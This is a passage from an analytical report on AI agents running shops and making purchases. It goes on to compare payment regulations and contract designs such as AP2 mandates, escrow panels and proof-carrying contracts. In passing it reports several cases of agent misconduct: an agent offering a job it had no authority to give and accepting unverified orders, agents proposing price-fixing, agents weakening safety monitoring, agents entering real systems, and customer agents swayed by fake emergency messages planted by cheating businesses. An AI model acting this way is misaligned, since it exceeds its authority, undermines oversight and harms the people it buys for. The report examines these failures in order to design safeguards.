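Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Cash then cancelled the plan. Few human shopkeepers would know about that law, so the mistake is forgivable, but the agents needed a person to catch it. Even knowing the law might not have stopped them. In Vending-Bench, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law but later proposed similar schemes.

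When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius asked what they had taken so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It did not say that the chief executive would have to approve until another employee objected. An escrow officer would normally refer such a question to a superior before making an offer.

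Claudius also failed to check who was entitled to give it instructions. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague, Mihir, had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the agent with choosing a leader, and announced that Mihir had become the real chief executive. The experimenters had to take back control. In escrow, the equivalent would be changing the instructions because a stranger wrote to say that everyone agreed.

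Anthropic's employees were deliberately testing the agent, which makes such failures look more common than they would be in an ordinary shop, but the failures do show what a determined person can achieve. *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports that a similar machine, which Andon Labs and Anthropic put in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, was also easy to manipulate.

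Two findings from outside commerce also concern agents whose instructions did not fit the situation. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems after testers told the models they were in a simulation. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

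An agent that trusts its instructions that much could also close on a house after reading an email about a fire there. None of the studies described here tested this, and such an experiment would be a better guide than the anecdotes about onions.

### Purchases that nobody wanted

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the office vending machine led to shops and cafés run by agents within about a year. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, with the aim of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff but also placed large unnecessary orders. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) refers to one of its mistakes.

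At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones (Willison 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah 2026) reports that the café had sold more than $5,700 of goods since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, though setup costs may explain much of the spending.

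Mona had permission to buy eggs but didn't know something about the kitchen that anyone standing in it would have known. An agent buying a house similarly depends on an inspector to learn the state of the roof, and may not realise it needs to ask.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents as both buyers and sellers in a week-long market for its employees' belongings. A Claude model interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and could close deals without asking its owner. The agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods. The employees rated the deals at about 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

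One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The first one had not come up in the interview, and the rules prevented the agent from asking. Under the ask-or-act rule, asking would almost certainly have been worthwhile, since a question takes a few seconds and a second snowboard is nearly useless. Another agent bought itself 19 ping-pong balls for $3, which was within its instructions because its owner had told it to choose itself a present for less than $5.

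The market also showed that some bad deals never become disputes because the people who lose out don't know a better deal was possible. Anthropic secretly ran three more versions in which the sales were only simulated. In two of these, people had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus.

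Microsoft researchers and colleagues studied a larger, simulated market, which tests how agents choose rather than how they handle any of the three failures. In the market that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built, agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The purchase was worth something only if it met every requirement, so the customer's gain was

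*value of the order (if it met every requirement, otherwise zero) − price paid.*

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool supplied the three best matches, but did less well when they had to search for themselves. More search results often led to worse outcomes. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

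The agents also tended to take the first offer, choosing it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for a fast reply. The effect was smaller in some conditions, such as when GPT-4.1 bought from contractors and chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. Even so, a business in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its prices. A home buyer's agent with the same habit might accept the first quote for a roof repair and never see a cheaper one.

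Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat. One description claimed a false mention in the Michelin restaurant guide. Another gave the customers' agents a fake emergency message accusing competitors of food poisoning and credit card fraud. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the cheating business. Developers now tell their models to ignore such fake instructions, and the large gap between models suggests that better ones can learn to do so.

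In the runs that Bansal and colleagues examined by hand, one weak model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes paid for far too much without being tricked and without any clear basis for choosing, criticising its own actions as it carried them out. Its customers could not have got their money back, because agents in the market could only search, send and receive messages, propose orders and pay. Bansal and colleagues designed the system so that others could add refunds later, and they recommend that people keep control of high-stakes transactions.

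## Payment rules and contract designs for AI agents

Customers in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market had no way to get their money back. American shoppers often do, because federal rules limit their losses when someone uses their card or bank account without permission. But those rules deal mainly with thieves and relatives who overspend, and are poorly suited to cases where a shopper's own AI agent buys the wrong thing.

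### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Regulation E covers electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments. If a thief makes a payment and the consumer reports it within two days of finding out, the consumer loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a report within 60 days, and after that there is no limit, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks. The bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the payment.

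Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a payment is unauthorised if another person initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable for payments that exceed that permission, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If a father lends his son a debit card to buy $60 of groceries and the son spends $600 on a games console, the father is liable for the whole $600. If a thief had taken the card and the father had reported it the next day, he would have lost at most $50.

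A shopper who connects an AI agent to a bank account is in much the same position as the father. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats it as largely settled that the customer, rather than the bank, is responsible. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain and asks whether giving an agent access to an account counts as handing over a card. Lande (2026), writing for another law firm, thinks purchases by agents could dramatically increase banks' liability.

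The wording is somewhat unclear, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the person is the company that runs the agent, or that the customer made the payment using software. The customer bears the loss under either reading.

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. The cap does not apply if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. Someone has apparent authority if the cardholder's words or actions make them reasonably seem authorised. Here too, the cardholder is liable for a relative or colleague who overspends, and Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions.

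A house buyer has less protection than either kind of card user, because the remaining $70,000 goes by wire and state law governs wires. As Goodwin explains, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank then follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound even by a payment that nobody authorised. A buyer whose agent used the right password to wire $70,000 to a forged account would probably have no claim against the bank.

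That leaves a claim against the company that provided the agent. Goodwin finds no statute that settles such claims, so a court would look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Participants in a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small losses this way. Suing over $400 costs more than the amount lost, and providers' terms often prevent customers from suing as a group.

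### A card dispute as delayed judgement

An escrow holder keeps the money until someone settles the argument, whereas a card payment goes through first and the argument comes later. Regulation Z lets a cardholder dispute a purchase that they did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* sets out the procedure. For something bought on 3 March that appears on a statement sent on 31 March, it would run as follows:

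1. The cardholder must write to the card issuer by 30 May, 60 days after the statement. They need not contact the merchant first.
2. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days. Meanwhile the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it.
3. The issuer makes a reasonable investigation. It may ask for the cardholder's help, but may not reject the claim just because they will not swear a statement.
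4. If the cardholder wrote on the last possible day, the issuer must decide by 31 July, after two full billing cycles. It may not take back a refund later, even if new evidence shows that it was wrong.

The card issuer decides who is right, so someone there has discretion that an escrow officer lacks. This can delay the outcome by up to five months in this example, and the merchant may not know during that time whether it will keep the money.

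Under the same procedure, an issuer that misses its deadline generally has to credit the cardholder. Unresponsive merchants were a greater problem in 2020, when the pandemic closed many businesses. Like the title insurers, the CFPB responded to an event its rule had not covered by allowing more time. It said that issuers could take longer if they had made good-faith efforts and the merchant could not respond. Cardholders kept their right to withhold payment throughout. The CFPB withdrew the concession in April 2021 in its *Rescission of Statement of Policy on Supervisory and Enforcement Practices* (2021).

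Disputes work less well for an agent's mistakes. If an agent buys its owner a snowboard he already has, the merchant has still delivered what the agent ordered. The rule does not cover the quality of goods that a customer has accepted. It also counts acceptance by the customer's "designee", so a merchant could argue that the agent accepted the goods on the owner's behalf. Goodwin gives a harder example, in which an agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could argue that the agent's authority was implicitly limited to buying a usable ticket.

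Goodwin warns merchants that some customers who simply regret a purchase will claim that the delivery failed. If the customer wins the dispute, the merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant that loses many disputes can face penalties or lose its card service.

### What banks, card networks and enforcers want

Banks have begun to write terms that put the risk of using AI agents on customers. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, in force since 24 November 2026, the bank may treat a request made through a third-party AI tool as the customer's own, and may block some tools. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that other major banks are moving to keep agents out of customers' accounts and that lawyers expect the disputes to reach court. Some retailers take a similar approach, including Target, which treats an agent's choices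 as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

Enforcers are less willing to leave the loss with consumers. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026)). In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

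The card networks have concentrated on records and controls. Visa requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to register, check the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records of each transaction, as Goodwin describes. A company that complies probably avoids Visa's fines but can still face a claim from its own customer.

The Consumer Bankers Association expects little federal action soon and suggests private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks. Such rules have a good precedent, because the major card networks voluntarily reduced cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments to zero. But the association warns that an agent looking for the lowest price might pay through a newer system, such as one based on digital currencies, that has no such protection, and the customer might not notice until something went wrong.

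In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) doubts that private standards will settle liability, since every company helping to write them would prefer that someone else pay. Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who also founded an AI company, suggests assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar with chip cards, making the party that had not adopted the technology bear certain counterfeit losses.

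One of Wagman's examples shows how hard this rule could be to apply. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The agent's provider could have prevented the wrong weekend most cheaply, and the airline could have done the same for the missing bags. The user could perhaps have said more about the hotel. Somebody would have to work out how much each mistake cost, so the rule would still need a judge of some kind.

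### Signed spending mandates

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, avoids much of this problem because a person has to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, since an agent that needs approval each time does little more than speed up checkout. The alternative is for the user to approve and sign limits in advance.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, does this with mandates, which are digital records that nobody can alter without breaking the signature. It has more than 100 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *AP2*, the protocol has three types:

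- A cart mandate is for a user who is present. The user signs the exact list of goods, and the merchant's signature guarantees delivery and refund conditions.
- An intent mandate is for a user who is away. It sets a spending cap, the types of merchant the agent may use, and a period in which it may buy.
- A payment mandate covers the payment itself.

An intent mandate for the house might allow one payment of up to $400,000 to a title company before 30 June. If the house burned down or the buyer died on 28 June, the mandate would still permit the payment until it expired, unless someone revoked it. The short period therefore partly serves the purpose of the agency law rule that notice of the principal's death ends an agent's authority, but it would also end the mandate if the purchase were merely delayed.

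In a dispute, a mandate is good evidence of what the user signed. Wagman points out that it cannot prove the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. Wagman proposes that mandates also record the user's priorities and the conditions under which the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have required the agent to ask about the flights but not the hotel, and a user who tried to list every preference would soon face the drafting costs that keep ordinary contracts short.

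Wagman also wants agents to have a duty of loyalty, which would include disclosing commissions, as Kolt and colleagues suggest. OpenAI currently takes no share of Wallet purchases, but that could change. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that in house sales, an estate agent must already tell the buyer if someone else is paying the agent.

### The Legal Context Protocol

A mandate records what the buyer wanted, but the parties may also disagree about the seller's terms. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to record those terms (*AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026)). Sellers publish their terms where an agent can find them. A digital fingerprint shows which version applied to the deal, and the terms can name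 the governing law and where to take a dispute (*Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*).

The protocol can also make an agent stop. An example in the Legal Context Protocol documentation works like this:

1. A company tells its buying agent to sign only commitments below $10,000 and to get a person's approval for anything above $10,000.
2. A seller asks the company to promise to spend at least $25,000 a year.
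3. The agent checks the fingerprint of the seller's terms, compares the sum with its limit and refers the deal to a person.
4. The person reads the terms, the amount and the clauses on disputes, and approves.
5. The agent signs.

These instructions also leave a gap at exactly $10,000, a sum the agent cannot sign for but is not required to ask a person about. A cautious developer would make it ask, but Compound's loss of around $60 million began with a mix-up between ">" and ">=".

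PYMNTS reports that the protocol can also stop unfamiliar purchases, which is more useful for unforeseen events than a limit on price. But the agent or its software still has to recognise that a purchase is unfamiliar. A payment to the right title company, for the agreed price, on the agreed day would still look familiar after the fire. If the person who must approve the payment is on a long flight, the agent waits, and the buyer could lose the deposit.

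The protocol leaves the hardest disputes to people. Its documentation says that a signature alone does not settle whether an agent had authority, and the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* says that it does not correct a model's mistakes. Users can attach arbitration, mediation or escrow, or have software compare what the seller promised with what it delivered before releasing the money. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests this check for small, frequent purchases, where a later dispute would cost more than it was worth.

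Four Pillars, a research firm, sees the protocol as a return to the ordinary legal system after attempts to settle disputes on blockchains. The association earns fees from arbitration, so it has an interest in that outcome. Even so, a clear record of the terms probably makes an arbitrator's work much easier.

### Choosing the arbitrator in advance

*ADRP* (2026), a draft internet standard, would add another signed record to AP2. When people deploy an agent, they sign a mandate naming the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. The draft separates disputes by whether a program can resolve them. For example, a program can check the signed records to see whether the agent paid more than its limit. An arbitrator, who can be a person or an AI model, may have to decide whether the goods match the order.

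The draft does not specify how to write the criteria the arbitrator applies, which would cause trouble for a job like a roof repair. The arbitrator could easily check that "the roofer has uploaded a photograph of the finished roof," but that criterion is nearly useless. A useful criterion, such as "the roof is properly repaired," would leave the buyer and seller with their original dispute.

Under the version of *ADRP* published in April 2026, silence counts as approval. An agent can flag a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute, which requires a fee that is refunded only if the principal wins. These rules discourage frivolous claims, but a principal who is in hospital when the dispute period ends loses the right to object, even if the agent noticed the problem on the first day. By contrast, the sellers in South San Francisco who ignored the escrow company's letters did not risk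 losing money until there was a lawsuit.

### Escrow, a bond and a panel

Agents can also hire other agents, or people. For such work, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomasev et al., 2026) proposes that the customer's payment go into escrow and that the worker put up a bond. After the worker reports that the job is done, the customer would have a set period to object. If the customer objects, a panel of humans or AI systems would decide.

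With invented figures, suppose a roofer accepts $9,000 for a repair that costs $8,000 to do well. A poor patch would cost only $2,000, and the customer would notice it 40 percent of the time. A roofer whose poor work comes to light loses the payment and the bond, *B*. Doing the work badly therefore earns, on average,

*0.6 × 7,000 − 0.4 × (2,000 + B) = 3,400 − 0.4B.*

Good work earns $1,000, so the bond has to exceed $6,000 to make good work the better choice.

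That calculation assumes an honest customer and a panel that never errs. A dishonest customer might also challenge good work to get a free roof. If the panel wrongly sided with such a customer one time in ten, a good roofer with a $6,000 bond would lose $500 on average and would refuse the job. The job is worth taking only if the panel is wrong less than one time in 15.

Suppose each member of the panel is right 80 percent of the time. If they make mistakes independently, a panel of three is wrong about 10 percent of the time and a panel of five about 6 percent, so five would be enough. Five copies of the same AI model might instead make the same mistakes, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop did, and be wrong 20 percent of the time. A mixed panel of people and different models would be safer but slower.

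The challenge period helps with an unforeseen event only if somebody notices it in time. If a roof first leaks in heavy rain a month after the roofer is paid, the panel can no longer consider it.

### An agent that must prove its case

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) would block each action until the agent proves that it meets the contract. The agent writes the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Others do not have to trust the agent's reasoning, because Lean rejects a faulty proof however persuasive the agent sounds.

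A trip like Wagman's shows what such a proof would cover. Suppose the family's contract has four clauses:

1. The trip costs no more than $5,000.
2. The family leaves on 12 June and returns on 19 June.
3. Every connection between flights lasts at least two hours.
4. The hotel is close to the beach.

The agent finds flights for $2,400, a hotel for $2,100 and a hire car for $450. For the first clause it proves that

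*2,400 + 2,100 + 450 = 4,950 ≤ 5,000.*

The dates and connections are equally easy to prove. An agent that tried to book the wrong weekend could not produce a proof, so the booking would fail. The third clause would also have prevented Goodwin's one-hour connection, but only because someone thought to write it.

Lean cannot check whether a hotel is close to the beach. The family could replace the fourth clause with "within one kilometre of the beach", which is easy to prove. But that clause would admit a hotel 900 metres away on the far side of a motorway and exclude one 1,050 metres away along a pleasant path. Alternatively, the contract could leave the question to an expert the parties have chosen, whose answer the agent would use in its proof. The expert would then interpret the contract as a judge would, and the proof would be only as reliable as the expert's answer. If the expert never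 replied, the agent could not complete the proof, so the family would get no booking.

The contract does not address checked bags. If each of the four family members pays $50 to check a bag in each direction, the trip costs $400 more, for a total of $5,350. Whether the agent broke the first clause depends on whether "the trip" includes baggage, and the family may have had no view on that when it signed. Lean would accept the proof under either definition. Similarly, MakerDAO's core contracts had passed formal verification before its auctions sold ether for nothing.

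The proof also depends on the agent's information being current. If the agent proves from its timetable that a connection lasts two hours and the flight is then cancelled, the proof remains valid but is no longer relevant. Even so, the design removes a kind of error that the other designs catch only afterwards, if at all. It suits a contract with many numerical limits better than one that depends on how the words "repair the roof" are interpreted.

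### A contract that is also the court

*The Agent Economy* (2026) makes the boldest claim for code, that a smart contract can be the agreement, the escrow and the court at once. The claim is largely right about the agreement and the escrow. In the CT-Bench game, coded contracts helped agents that needed each other's chips, and a program that holds both sides of a swap can deliver them together. Comparison with the other designs suggests that the claim about the court is much weaker.

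| Design | In a dispute | If a party is missing | In an unforeseen state | Who has the remaining discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card dispute | The issuer investigates and may refund | The issuer can decide without the merchant | Helps only if the dispute fits a listed ground | The card issuer |
| AP2 mandate | Shows what the user signed | Expires at the end of its period | Allows any payment within the limits | The agent |
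| Legal Context Protocol | Shows the terms and where to take the dispute | A large purchase waits for approval | Pauses only if a limit or warning applies | The person who approves, then an arbitrator or judge |
| ADRP | A program or an arbitrator decides | Silence counts as approval | Depends on the criteria for the goods | The arbitrator |
| Escrow, bond and panel | The panel decides | The worker is paid if nobody objects | Helps if someone objects in time | The panel |
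| Proof-carrying contract | Blocks actions without a proof | No expert's answer means no action | Allows whatever the clauses allow | The experts and whoever wrote the clauses |
| Smart contract as court | Applies its own conditions | Follows its default, or holds the money forever | Runs as written | Nobody, unless the code names someone |

If programmers add an arbitrator or a Kleros-style jury to a smart contract, the contract carries out their judgement instead of deciding disputes itself. Without either, nobody can resolve cases the code doesn't cover.

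A smart contract also cannot pay out more money than it holds. Suppose the poor patch lets in rain that does $20,000 of damage. A contract holding the roofer's $6,000 bond and the customer's $9,000 payment could give the customer both, but the $9,000 was the customer's own money, so $14,000 of the damage would remain uncovered. A judge could order the roofer to pay the rest. If an AI agent had taken the job, the judge would first have to find the person or company behind it, and a smart contract that records only an account address may not identify them.
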